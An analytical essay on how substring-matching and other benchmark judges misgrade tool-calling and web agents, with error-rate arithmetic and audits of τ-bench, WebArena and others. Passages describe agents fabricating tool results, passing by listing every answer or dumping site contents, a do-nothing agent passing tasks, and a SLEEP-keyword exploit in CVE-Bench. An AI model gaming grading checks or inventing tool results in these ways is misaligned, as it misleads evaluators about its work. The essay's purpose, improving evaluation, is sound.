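Gurram tested the labels with a structured validator, a program that checks the trace itself against the correct tool results. On 85 of the labelled runs, the validator and the majority of the annotators both marked 19 answers right and 48 wrong. They disagreed on the other 18, which gives a κ of about 0.53. An adjudicator then checked what the tools would have returned to correct calls in those 18 cases. These results supported the validator in 16 cases, neither side in two, and the annotators in none.

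If the adjudication is right, at least 16 of the 85 human labels (19%) are wrong. If the 67 shared verdicts are also all correct, a perfect judge would agree with the annotators on at most 69 of the 85 runs, and its κ would be between 0.53 and 0.59. The best LLM judge in the third version scored 0.54. On these labels, a perfect judge and one that shares many of the annotators' mistakes could have almost the same κ.

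The labelling errors also affect the substring judge's result. If the validator is right about all 85 runs, and the annotators' mistakes are unrelated to which answers the rule accepts, labels this inaccurate would shrink the measured gap between the judge's TPR and FPR to 50–58% of its true size. A true gap of zero would still be measured as zero, but the upper limit of 0.17 for κ could correspond to a true value of around 0.3.

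The assumption that the mistakes are unrelated may well be false. A keyword rule and a person who has no temperature to check could both wrongly accept a fluent answer that names the right city. Such shared mistakes would make the rule look more accurate than it is. The human labels therefore can't establish how accurately the rule identifies the true outcome, but they show that it fails to reproduce the judgments of people with the same information.

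Only one person adjudicated the 16 cases, so there is no measure of how often a second adjudicator would have agreed. That person also used the same correct tool results that the validator uses. An adjudicator who accepts those results as the standard will side with the validator unless it has misread an answer or misapplied a rule. The 16 cases are therefore good evidence that the validator read the answers properly, but weaker evidence that its standard for a correct answer is right. Nobody adjudicated the 67 runs on which the validator and the annotators agreed, and some of those shared verdicts could be wrong.

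Gurram also developed parts of the validator while looking at some of the same data, so its rules for extracting values may fit these answers better than they would fit new ones. Gurram acknowledges this and notes that the validator's unit tests and the adjudication reduce the risk but don't remove it. A cleaner test would finalize the validator before collecting new runs, and give several annotators the correct tool results before they label anything.

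Even with these reservations, many of the labels are plausibly wrong, because the annotators were supposed to check values they had never seen. Showing them the correct results would have been easy, since the simulators can regenerate those results at any time.

### One harness, one kind of run, older models

All the runs used a single harness, which affected the mistakes agents made. It didn't show the models the tools' parameter schemas, the lists of arguments each tool expects, so agents often had to guess the names and formats. In a re-run with the schemas visible, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on uncorrupted tasks, as measured by the validator, rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The harness also accepted final answers written before the tool had run, which made fabricated results more common. A different harness would have produced a different mix of right and wrong answers, and κ depends on that mix.

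The 100 human labels cover only runs from the corrupted-argument experiment. These runs are hard for a keyword rule to judge, because an agent that receives a plausible but wrong result tends to write a confident answer on the right topic. Agents in ordinary runs also fail in ways that are easier to spot. For example, the reply "I could not complete this request" shares no word with "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so the rule would correctly reject it. The judge might therefore agree with human labels better than chance on a sample with many such failures, but the 100 labels don't test this.

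The models are old by the standards of late 2026. Stronger agents probably make fewer formatting errors and skip fewer tool calls, but they remain vulnerable to bad tool results. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 search results with the right answer replaced by a plausible false one. All four models repeated the false answer roughly half the time. They did so 33% to 40% of the time even on questions they had answered correctly without searching. Gurram corrupted the agent's request rather than the tool's result, but either kind of corruption can lead to a fluent, relevant answer with a wrong value in it.

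## How wrong answers pass a substring match

Gurram's substring judge accepted wrong answers about as often as right ones, mainly because the reference repeats the question and so do most answers, right or wrong.

### References that repeat the question

With a reference such as Gurram's "Weather analysis for Mumbai", a rule can't separate a right temperature from a wrong one. It can still reject off-topic wrong answers, such as error messages, which can keep the FPR below the TPR. Suppose the rule accepts 70% of the answers that address the question and 10% of those that don't, and that all right answers address it. If half of the wrong answers address the question, the FPR is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%, and J is 0.30. If 90% of them do, the FPR is 64%. If all of them do, the FPR is 70%, the same as the TPR, and J is zero. The judge therefore becomes less accurate when an agent's failures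 change from error messages to plausible wrong answers, even if the rule stays the same.

### Rules that need only one matching word

An any-keyword rule gives a wrong answer several chances to match. Suppose a reference has k keywords, and each appears in a wrong answer with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that none of them appears is (1 − r)^k, so the rule accepts the answer with probability

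1 − (1 − r)^k

If three keywords each appear independently in 40% of wrong answers, a rule that requires at least one of them accepts 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, of those answers. A rule that required all three would accept 0.4³, or 6.4%.

Adding the gold value to the reference does surprisingly little good if one match is still enough. Suppose the gold value appears in 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, while each word from the question appears in 40% of both. If the reference contains the gold value and m words from the question, the TPR is 1 − 0.1 × 0.6^m and the FPR is 1 − 0.95 × 0.6^m. Subtracting gives

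J = 0.85 × 0.6^m

| Question words in the reference | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 5.0% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 94.0% | 43.0% | 0.51 |
| 2 | 96.4% | 65.8% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 97.8% | 79.5% | 0.18 |

Each question word makes the rule accept 40% of the answers it would otherwise have rejected. Most of these are wrong, because the gold value already matches most of the right ones. Gurram's references contained no answers, so J would start at zero, and more question words would only raise the TPR and FPR together.

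Real keywords aren't independent. An answer that mentions Mumbai is more likely than other answers to mention the weather, and this overlap lowers the acceptance rate. If the three keywords always appeared together, the rule would accept only 40% of wrong answers. But r rises with the length of the answer, and agents often write several sentences.

Some matches have nothing to do with the topic. Gurram doesn't describe a list of common words for the rule to skip, so "with" would count as a keyword in a reference such as "Meeting with Priya". If the program searches for characters rather than whole words, "event" would also match "prevented" and "eventually".

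### Negation and the role of a word

An agent may answer a request to delete a calendar event with "I could not find the event, so nothing was deleted." If the reference is "Event deleted", a keyword rule accepts this answer, even if it requires both words. A rule that requires the whole reference rejects it because the two words aren't next to each other, but would accept "No event deleted". Rejecting every answer that contains "not" would wrongly fail an agent that wrote, "The event is deleted and will not appear in your calendar."

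In their checklist for benchmark designers, Zhu and colleagues ask whether a substring judge handles negation words such as "not", whether an agent can pass by listing every possible answer, and whether the expected text is complex enough to prevent guessing. τ-bench and WebArena failed all three checks.

A wrong answer can also contain the expected words but use them differently. "I moved the meeting from 3 pm to 4 pm" and "I moved the meeting from 4 pm to 3 pm" contain the same words, but only one can be correct. Zhu and colleagues found a case of this in CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack web applications. In one type of attack, the attacker adds a command to a database query that makes the database pause if a guess about its contents is right. The delay tells the attacker whether the guess was right. The benchmark checked for this attack by searching the database's log for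 the pause command, SLEEP. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even where the database would never execute it. This raised measured performance by 32.5 percentage points.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating checking programs for agent tasks, reports a similar flaw in a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. For a task in survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event such as death, the benchmark's checker searched the agent's script for five text patterns without running it. A single line of code that never executes could satisfy all five. The checker passed a solution with random numbers in place of the survival times. These two cases show that searching a log or a program for text has the same weakness as searching a final answer.

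### The wrong city or patient

An answer about the wrong person or place still contains most of the expected words. If the request is to schedule a checkup for patient P003, the answer "I have scheduled a checkup for patient P004" contains "checkup" and "patient". A rule that required every expected word would reject it because "P003" is missing.

Requiring the name doesn't help if the answer gives the right name with the wrong data, as when an agent reports Delhi's weather as Mumbai's because the harness changed the city in its tool call. In runs where such a corrupted call executed without an error, Gurram found the substituted value in only 22.1% of the answers. Most of the wrong answers in these runs probably gave no sign of the substitution, so a judge would have needed the correct result to detect them.

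Gurram also measured how the substring judge responds to this kind of mistake. Seven models each attempted the same tasks twice, once normally and once with a corrupted argument, giving 1,085 pairs of runs. The structured validator estimates how many runs were right.

| Runs | Correct according to the validator | Accepted by the substring judge |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,085 pairs, normal run | 47.6% | 65.0% |
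| All 1,085 pairs, corrupted run | 25.5% | 68.2% |
| 376 pairs in which the corrupted call ran cleanly, normal run | 73.7% | 63.3% |
| The same 376 pairs, corrupted run | 29.0% | 72.9% |

In the 376 pairs, the share of correct runs fell by almost 45 percentage points, while the share that the substring judge accepted rose by almost 10. Gurram's explanation is that an answer naming the wrong city still contains other words from the reference. This explains why acceptance didn't fall along with correctness, but not why it rose.

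Part of the rise in the 376 pairs may come from how Gurram chose them. The selection requires a working tool call in the corrupted run but not in the normal one, so some of the normal runs may have ended in errors that the rule could detect. In the full set, which doesn't have this problem, the rise is only 3.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 6.0), so the true rise could be very small.

The validator's records also show why a keyword rule finds so few signs of failure in the wording. In 286 of the 1,085 pairs, the normal run was correct and the corrupted run was wrong. In 135 of those 286, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument and reported values that the correct tool result didn't support. Another 87 ended with an incomplete run or a refusal, and in those the wording might have revealed the failure.

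### Answers that list every candidate

A containment rule checks only whether an answer includes the expected text. If a user asks for the cheapest of ten flights and an agent lists all ten without choosing one, the answer passes because it includes the right flight. This happens even when the rule requires the complete gold value.

Zhu and colleagues report that an agent can exploit substring matching in WebArena by copying the contents of a website into its answer. They also found that the benchmark's LLM judge accepts an empty reply when the expected answer is "N/A". They estimate that problems with WebArena's answer checks raise agents' scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. This increase is far too small to reduce the agreement between the benchmark's verdicts and human labels to chance.

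Short gold values are the easiest to match by accident. Zhu and colleagues give "4" as an example of a required text in τ-bench. If a rule searches for the character rather than the number, an answer with 20 random digits will contain a 4 with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An answer that includes an order number, a date and a few prices can easily have 20 digits.

### Fabricated tool results

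An agent that never runs a tool can also write an answer full of matching words. In Gurram's experiments, this happened mostly because of how the harness read the model's output.

The harness expected plain text with labels. To use a tool, the model wrote "Action:" followed by the request, and to finish, it wrote "Final Answer:" followed by its reply. The model should have stopped after the action so that the harness could run the tool and send back the result. But a language model generates text until it ends its response or something stops it, so it could continue past the action, predict the tool's result, and write a final answer based on that prediction.

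Many harnesses prevent this with a stop sequence, text that makes generation stop. Gurram's harness had no stop sequence after the action. When a response contained both labels, the harness took the final answer and ended the run without executing the action.

Across the nine proprietary models, 469 runs with the corrupted-argument setting contained no tool call. In 462 of them (98.5%), the model had written an action requesting a tool and a final answer in the same response, and the harness had discarded the request.

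Writing both at once doesn't always produce a fabricated result. Gurram doesn't count an answer as fabricated if it is empty, refuses the request, contains only a placeholder or only says what the agent intends to do. The table gives the rates for all 13 models, first by fixed rules and then by an LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini. The last column uses the LLM judge's verdicts and covers only runs without a tool call.

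| Model | Runs | Runs with a tool call | Fabricated (rules) | Fabricated (LLM judge) | Fabricated among runs without a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 200 | 5% | 38.5% | 65.5% | 131 of 190 |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 37% | 42.5% | 48.5% | 97 of 126 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 200 | 61% | 17.0% | 26.0% | 52 of 78 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 200 | 59.5% | 18.0% | 23.0% | 46 of 81 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50 | 76% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 9 of 12 |
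| GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 40% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 29 of 120 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 200 | 85% | 11.0% | 14.0% | 28 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 86% | 10.5% | 12.0% | 24 of 28 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 88% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 200 | 70% | 6.5% | 8.0% | 16 of 60 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 200 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1 of 2 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% | None without a call |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 200 | 99.5% | 0% | 0% | 0 of 1 |

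The LLM judge agreed with 96.4% of the cases the rules flagged, so the rules rarely flag an honest answer. But they miss between a quarter and a third of the cases the judge finds, so the rules' rates are lower bounds. Gurram treats the LLM judge's rates as provisional because nobody has yet checked them against human labels.

Models with fewer tool calls generally fabricated more, but the harness doesn't explain all of the differences. It let both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini invent results. GPT-4o-mini did so in 24% of the 120 runs where it made no tool call, while GPT-4.1-mini did so in 28 of 30 such runs (93%).

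Changing the interface can remove much of the opportunity to fabricate tool results. With native function calling, a model sends its tool requests in a separate structured format, so the harness doesn't have to find them in running text. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs in Gurram's harness and in 93.5% with native function calling. If it had still fabricated a result in two-thirds of the runs without a call, its overall fabrication rate would have dropped from 26% to about 4%. Gurram doesn't report the actual rate, and the comparison covers only one model. A stop sequence after the action should have a similar effect, as should a harness that rejects any final answer that follows an unexecuted request.

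Simulated tools don't seem to have caused the problem. In a separate pilot, four OpenAI models attempted the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and with real ones, such as web search and a Python interpreter. The models gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones. The 95% confidence interval for the change from simulated to real tools is −5.6 to +1.2 percentage points.

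A judge that reads only the final answer cannot detect whether the result was fabricated. Suppose two runs both end with "The weather in Mumbai is 27 °C." In one, the agent called the weather tool and reported its result. In the other, the model wrote the number before any tool had run. The judge receives identical text, so a fixed rule must give both runs the same verdict. If the reference included the correct temperature, the judge could reject a wrong invented value, but it would still pass an invented value that happened to be right.

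Gold values help even less when the user asks for an action, because the agent can copy them from the request into a false confirmation. Zhang and colleagues built a system that generates checking programs, and saw some of these programs accept runs in which the conversation contradicted the database. They therefore added a rule that gives the database precedence over the agent's messages.

Fabricated answers are also likely to pass a keyword rule, because a model without a tool result has little to write from except the question and tends to repeat the question's words. In 351 of Gurram's 1,085 pairs, neither run executed a tool. The substring judge accepted 68.7% of the normal runs in these pairs, compared with about 63% in the other 734. It was slightly more likely to accept an agent that had never used a tool, so Gemini-2.0-Flash could score well while running almost none.

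### The agent that did nothing

An agent can pass some benchmark tasks without writing any answer. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that ended every τ-bench conversation immediately. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent based on GPT-4o.

To pass a τ-bench task, the agent had to satisfy two checks, one on the final database and one on required text. In one airline task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket, see that it is non-refundable and refuse. Refusing leaves the database unchanged, as does doing nothing. The task also has no required text, so an agent that does nothing passes both checks.

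None of the tasks in the 38% requires a change to the database or a particular word in the reply. The do-nothing agent would fail them if they required either. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post by ddkang, attributes the result to substring matching and database matching together. This accurately describes the scoring system, but the substring rule didn't accept any wrong text in these tasks, because it had no text to match.

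To test the text check, Zhu and colleagues used an agent that printed all the data it could reach. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. Printing data doesn't change the database, so this agent also passes every task that the do-nothing agent passes. Text matching accounts for only the additional 2 percentage points in airline and 3.6 in retail, although Zhu and colleagues present the 40% as the overestimate that comes from letting agents list every possible answer. In the additional tasks, the database was supposed to stay unchanged and the printed data contained the required text.

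An agent that does nothing passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%), but real agents can score lower because they often act when they should refuse. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a 2025 paper on evaluating agents, reports results for 14 models on these tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, GPT-5 30%, GPT-4.1 16% and DeepSeek R1 10%. GPT-5 passed only 15 tasks, so it failed at least four that the do-nothing agent passed, presumably by making a change to the database that the airline's policy didn't allow. Passing a task that requires no action doesn't show that an agent understood the policy, although a low score on such tasks can reveal a real fault.

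The leaderboard's page for the original airline tasks now lists 24 of the 50 as having known problems with their grading or instructions, and its cleaned version keeps the other 26. The listed reasons for removal include wrong passenger details in the answer key, expected actions that break the airline's policy, and travel dates that have already passed. These are errors in the tasks rather than weaknesses in the scoring, so the cleaned version may still contain tasks that a do-nothing agent can pass.

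### Whether later versions fixed it

The airline tasks in τ²-Bench still have the flaw. Zhang and colleagues ran a do-nothing agent on each task and found 24 in which the reference solution makes no change to the database. The agent received full marks on the 23 of these that require no text. It failed the remaining one because that task does require text.

The flaw seems to remain after Sierra's corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks for τ³-Bench. Zhang and colleagues probably tested a version with those corrections, since it includes banking tasks, which weren't among the original three domains. *When Should an Agent Refresh?*, a 2026 paper that documents the benchmark's scoring, compares releases from October 2025 and March 2026. Airline tasks use the database check and the required-text check in both.

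If the airline domain still has 50 tasks, the do-nothing agent's score has risen from 38% to 46%. Corrections to the tasks may have contributed. When an answer key includes a cancellation that the policy forbids, correcting it makes an unchanged database the right outcome, so an agent can then pass that task by doing nothing.

The March 2026 release changed the retail tasks more. In 112 of the 114, it replaced the search for required text with an LLM judge that checks statements about the conversation. Only 40 of those 112 tasks contain any such statements, so the database check alone decides the result in the other 72, and in the two tasks that have no second check. An agent that does nothing can still pass any of these 74 tasks in which the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Neither paper reports how many such tasks there are.

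Requiring the agent to look up the ticket before it refuses would keep the do-nothing agent from passing. Zhang and colleagues note that τ²-Bench can check for expected tool calls, but the 24 airline tasks don't use this option. Requiring a word such as "non-refundable" in the reply would also make the do-nothing agent fail, but an agent could still pass by guessing the reason for the refusal without looking up the ticket.

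## How right answers fail a substring match

An agent can call the right tool, report the right result and still fail because its answer doesn't contain the expected string. These rejections lower the judge's true positive rate (TPR). Strict matching rules cause more of them, but even a rule that requires only one matching word rejects some right answers. In the normal runs of Gurram's 376 pairs, the structured validator passed 73.7% of the answers and the substring judge passed 63.3%. If the validator is right, the judge's TPR was at most 63.3/73.7, or 86%, and lower if any of the answers the judge passed were wrong.

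The reply "It is 27 °C with light rain" fully answers a question about the weather in Mumbai, but it fails the match because it shares no keyword with "Weather analysis for Mumbai". A reply that repeated the question would pass.

### Formats, synonyms and abbreviations

The table lists right answers that fail a rule requiring the whole reference, even if the rule ignores capitalization.

| Difference | Question | Reference | Agent's answer |
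|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | What did the order cost? | 1250 | It cost $1,250. |
| Date format | When is the checkup? | 2026-03-05 | It is on 5 March 2026. |
| Time format | When does the meeting start? | 15:00 | It starts at 3 pm. |
| Unit | How warm is it in Mumbai? | 27 °C | It is 80.6 °F. |
| Synonym | What is the status of my order? | shipped | It has been dispatched. |
| Abbreviation | Which city does the customer live in? | NYC | The customer lives in New York City. |

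Normalization can fix many format differences. The number rule in *TimeWarp* parses "57.7 million" and "13th" as numbers. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), a paper on using AI models to verify agents' work, repaired string checks in WebArena and its image-based counterpart, VisualWebArena. The repairs covered punctuation, number formats, special characters and time zones.

Some conversions need information that the text doesn't contain. "05/03/2026" means 5 March in Britain and 3 May in the United States. A unit converter also needs a tolerance, because an agent may round 80.6 °F to 81 °F.

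Synonyms are harder to handle because nobody can list every acceptable wording in advance. *AgentOccam* (2024), a paper on a web agent, found WebArena references that didn't match when the agent gave a name in full or a more complete answer than expected. Designers often use an LLM judge for such cases, but it can also reject correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues gave the LLM judge of MCP-Atlas, another tool-calling benchmark, a correct paraphrase of the reference for each of 500 tasks, it rejected 47.

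A format mismatch can also be the agent's fault. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask whether a text match accepts equivalent expressions and tolerates redundant words, but they count an answer as a true failure if it ignores a format that the user specified. A benchmark can fairly reject "5 March 2026" only if its instructions specify a different format, such as YYYY-MM-DD. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work on checking mathematical answers in which unstated assumptions about format lowered measured performance by 5.3%.

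Errors in the gold values can matter more than formatting. Gurram switched off or varied 20 of the structured validator's normalization and scoring choices, one at a time, and none of these changes affected more than 2% of its labels. Replacing the gold values derived from the questions with those in the original task files changed 16.4% of the labels. A plain substring rule would probably be more sensitive to formatting than this validator, which already extracts and normalizes values.

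### Long answers and several required values

A rule that searches only part of an answer can miss a value that is there. Suppose the reference is "27 °C, light rain", and the agent writes exactly that after 250 characters about the weather service, the location and the date. Gurram's match near the start rejects this answer because it searches only the first 200 characters.

In Gurram's judge, the keyword rule would still accept the answer because it contains "light" and "rain". A judge that used only the match near the start would fail agents that explain before they answer, even if those agents were more accurate than agents that answer at once.

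Requiring several values creates more opportunities for a mismatch. If a right answer gives each of n values in the expected form with probability s, independently of the others, then

TPR = sⁿ

With s at 90%, the formula gives a TPR of 90% for one value, 73% for three and 59% for five. An agent that writes one date in words will probably write the others that way too, so mismatches tend to occur together and the actual TPR falls less than this. Even so, the rule that best prevents lucky matches is also the most likely to reject a right answer for its wording.

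### Answers the author did not foresee

Some questions have correct answers that the reference doesn't include. A user might ask for a café within ten minutes' walk of the station, and the reference might be "Blue Door Café". An agent that replies "Green Lane Café is six minutes away" has done what the user asked, but its answer fails the substring match. Normalizing the text can't help because the two names refer to different cafés.

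The task's author may also have made a mistake in the expected answer. *AgentOccam* reports that some exact-match tasks in WebArena have typos there. A capable model tends to correct the typo and so fails the match, while a weaker agent that copied it would score higher.

Instructions can be unclear about what counts as finishing a task. In some of WebArena's shopping tasks, the agent must draft an email to the shop's owner, but the instructions don't specify whether to send it. The evaluator checks for an unsent email, so an agent that sends it can fail. *AgentOccam* left this check unchanged, although it describes the outcomes of such checks as questionable.

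In other tasks, nothing on the site meets all of the user's conditions. For some of these, *Let's Think in Two Steps* introduced a looser check that tests only whether the agent visited one of several plausible forums. This stops the evaluator from failing every run, but visiting a plausible forum doesn't show that the agent completed the task.

The $708 answer failed because the reference total, "1628", was wrong. The substring rule would have accepted the answer if the reference had been "708".

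### Correct refusals

Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel a flight, but the airline's policy doesn't allow it. The agent correctly replies, "I can't cancel this booking under the airline's rules." If the reference is "Flight cancelled", a rule that requires the whole phrase rejects the reply. Gurram's keyword rule rejects it too, because the reply contains neither "flight" nor "cancelled". The keyword rule would accept "This flight can't be cancelled", but it would also accept "I have cancelled the flight."

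τ-bench contained answer keys of this kind. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, describe a task in which the policy allows compensation for a delayed flight only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation. The customer wants neither, so the agent should look up the customer's details and issue nothing. The answer key instead contains a $150 certificate. In a retail task, the key exchanges an item for the identical item, although the policy requires a different option.

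These runs fail the database comparison, not the text check. But both checks depend on an answer key, and a wrong key can make either reject a correct refusal. Cuadron and colleagues released a corrected version of both domains, called τ-Bench Verified. According to EvalScope's *tau2 bench* page, τ³-Bench contains more than 75 task fixes.

WebArena originally used "N/A" as a catch-all answer for tasks that an agent couldn't complete. *WebArena Verified* has the agent report a status code instead, such as "not found" or "permission denied". The judge can then recognize a refusal without searching for particular words, and can also check that the agent gave the right reason.

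### An audit of four tool-calling benchmarks

To learn how often such failures occur, researchers have to review runs that the official judge rejected. Vaghasiya and colleagues found 92 disagreements in 496 runs (18.5%), and the table breaks them down by benchmark.

| Benchmark | Main method of judging | Runs | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Database comparison and checks on the agent's messages | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
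| BFCL v4 | Comparison of tool calls and simulator state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge checks the answer against a list of claims | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

The benchmark that searches the agent's messages for required text had the lowest error rate. LiveMCPBench had the highest, and its scores also vary widely between repeated runs. This isn't a controlled comparison of judging methods, because the tasks differ and the τ²-Bench agent used a different model from the other three.

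BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, shows that exact comparisons of data can fail in the same way as comparisons of text. Its judge rejected some runs over differences in punctuation or in parts of the simulator's state unrelated to the task. It also stopped some runs before the agent could correct an earlier mistake. But a state mismatch often reflected a real failure, such as a missing action, so the number of mismatches doesn't show how many correct runs the judge rejected.

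In 8 of the 11 disagreements on τ²-Bench, the benchmark rejected a correct run, and in the other 3 it passed an incorrect one. Vaghasiya and colleagues attribute the 8 rejections to either the database comparison or the text check on the agent's messages, but don't give a count for each. They describe only one case in detail, the $708 answer, which the text check rejected because the gold value was wrong. The text check therefore caused between 1 and 8 wrong rejections in 112 runs. They label the tasks as retail, but the $708 case is about flights, so the sample may include airline tasks.

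The three wrong passes had other causes. In one, a user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without returning either. The benchmark passed the run because the expected final database was the same as the starting one.

These counts are enough to rule out chance-level judging on this sample under most plausible pass rates. If R of the 112 runs were right, the TPR is 1 − 8/R, the FPR is 3/(112 − R), and

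J = 1 − 8/R − 3/(112 − R)

For any R from 40 to 90, J is between 0.76 and 0.81. This J covers the whole benchmark, including the database comparison, so it doesn't show how well the text check would work alone.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether τ²-Bench wrongly rejects correct solutions on 146 airline and banking tasks. They added something harmless to each task's reference solution, such as an extra call that only reads data, and the benchmark accepted every variant. But the test started from the benchmark's own solutions, so it couldn't detect wrong answer keys. Adding harmless calls also doesn't test whether the benchmark accepts different wording in the agent's messages.

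### Web agents

The best-known measurement for web agents is AgentRewardBench (2025), which *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* cites as earlier evidence that rule-based judges underreport success. An expert reviewed each run and judged whether the agent had succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself. For an agent based on GPT-4o, the official rules gave a success rate 16.7 percentage points below the experts' on WebArena and 18.5 points below on VisualWebArena. The rules also ranked GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL in the opposite order from the experts.

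Each gap equals the share of runs that the rules wrongly rejected minus the share they wrongly accepted. On WebArena, at least 16.7% of all GPT-4o runs must therefore have succeeded in the experts' judgment but failed under the rules.

String matching explains only part of these gaps, because the official rules also check web addresses, page contents and changes to a site. These checks can also reject good runs. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken the checks for 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, which lowered one agent's measured success rate on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

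*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* measured the problem with a newer model, GPT 5.5. The agent attempted the same 165 tasks under four settings, which differed in step limit and guidance. The automatic evaluator passed 192 of the 660 runs. Reviewers found another 47 successes among the rejected runs, which raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points, depending on the setting.

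If every run that the evaluator passed was correct, its true positive rate was 192/239, or 80%. Any wrong passes or overlooked successes would make the actual rate lower. This upper limit ranges from 75% to 84% across settings. The false positive rate is unknown because the reviewers checked only rejected runs.

The reviewers corrected a verdict when the evaluator had rejected an answer for using an equivalent format, harmless extra text or a different order that the user hadn't ruled out. They also corrected it when a final string rule had missed a successful change to the site. However, the audit doesn't break down the 47 cases by cause, and some involved the way the agent ended its run. In one task, the agent found a driving time of about three hours and 24 minutes but then produced several final actions in an invalid format, and the evaluator recorded an execution error.

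Zhu and colleagues found an error in the opposite direction for WebArena, an overestimate of 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points caused by wrong acceptances. Both findings can be true because a judge can make both kinds of error. If it wrongly rejected 7% of runs and wrongly accepted 4%, the measured success rate would be only 3 points too low, but 11% of the verdicts would be wrong.

### Repairs to WebArena's checks

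Researchers have been correcting WebArena's evaluators for several years. *AgentOccam* changed evaluators that had wrong labels or unsuitable matching functions, and reran two competing agents with the same changes so that its own agent wouldn't be the only one to benefit. It also reports that its agent still beat the baselines when given zero on every task with a modified evaluator.

*Let's Think in Two Steps* made only repairs that required no subjective judgment. It also corrected evaluators that had marked failed runs as successful, so its changes could lower an agent's score as well as raise it.

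*WebArena Verified* makes the most extensive repair. It replaces substring matching and requires agents to return their answers in a fixed structure, with separate fields for the outcome and the data they found, so the judge no longer has to find a price inside a sentence. False negatives fell by about 11% on the baseline agent that the project tested.

Strict checks of actions can still reject successful runs. For some tasks, WebArena Verified checks that the browser sent a particular request. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) presents Baya, an agent that can use a site's API instead. Baya can create the forum post a user asked for without sending the expected browser request, so the evaluator counts the run as a failure. The paper therefore used WebArena's original checks of text and page state for the affected tasks, while keeping the revised instructions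 and corrected answers from WebArena Verified.

### How the errors can cancel in the pass rate

Wrong rejections reduce the number of passes, while wrong acceptances increase it. The pass rate equals the true share of right answers, p, whenever the two kinds of error are equally frequent:

p(1 − TPR) = (1 − p)FPR

The judge can meet this condition even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The table shows four hypothetical judges applied to a set of answers, 60% of which are right.

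| Judge | TPR | FPR | Pass rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors of either kind | 95% | 5% | 59% | 0.90 |
| Accepts answers that repeat the question | 95% | 60% | 81% | 0.35 |
| Rejects unexpected formats and wording | 60% | 5% | 38% | 0.55 |
| Has both faults | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The judges with one fault have pass rates far from 60%, which might lead someone to investigate. The judge with both faults has exactly the right pass rate but a J of zero, so someone who checked only whether the overall score looks reasonable would favour it over the judge with few errors.

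In Gurram's 376 pairs, the substring judge's pass rate was 10 percentage points below the validator's on the normal runs and 44 points above it on the corrupted runs.

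## How judge errors change model rankings

People mostly use benchmark scores to compare models, and a judge can mislabel many answers without changing which model scores higher. Whether the ranking changes depends on how the judge's errors are spread across the models.

Rearranging the earlier formula for the share of accepted answers, q, gives the measured score of a model with a true success rate of p:

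q = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p = FPR + J × p

A model that never succeeds still scores FPR, and each additional point of true success adds only J points. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR for models A and B, the FPR cancels when we subtract one score from the other:

q(A) − q(B) = J × (p(A) − p(B))

Collot and colleagues derive the same result and describe the judge as a linear filter. When J is positive, the better model has the higher expected score, but the expected gap is only J times the true gap. When J is zero, every model has the same expected score, and any observed differences come from sampling noise.

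### Shrunken gaps and sample size

Suppose models A, B and C succeed on 80%, 60% and 40% of tasks, and the judge has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 60%, so J is 0.1. In the last column of the table, only the judge's FPR for model C changes, rising to 75%.

| Model | True success | Measured, same error rates | Measured, FPR of 75% for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 68% | 68% |
| B | 60% | 66% | 66% |
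| C | 40% | 64% | 73% |

With equal error rates, the models stay in the right order, but the 20-point gaps shrink to 2 points. On a benchmark with 300 tasks, A would outscore B only about 70% of the time. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would need about 8,700 tasks per model, compared with about 80 with a perfect judge.

These figures treat the two models' results as independent. If both models attempt the same tasks, comparing them task by task can reduce the number of tasks required, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends this pairing. But the number required still grows roughly in proportion to 1/J², so halving J roughly quadruples it.

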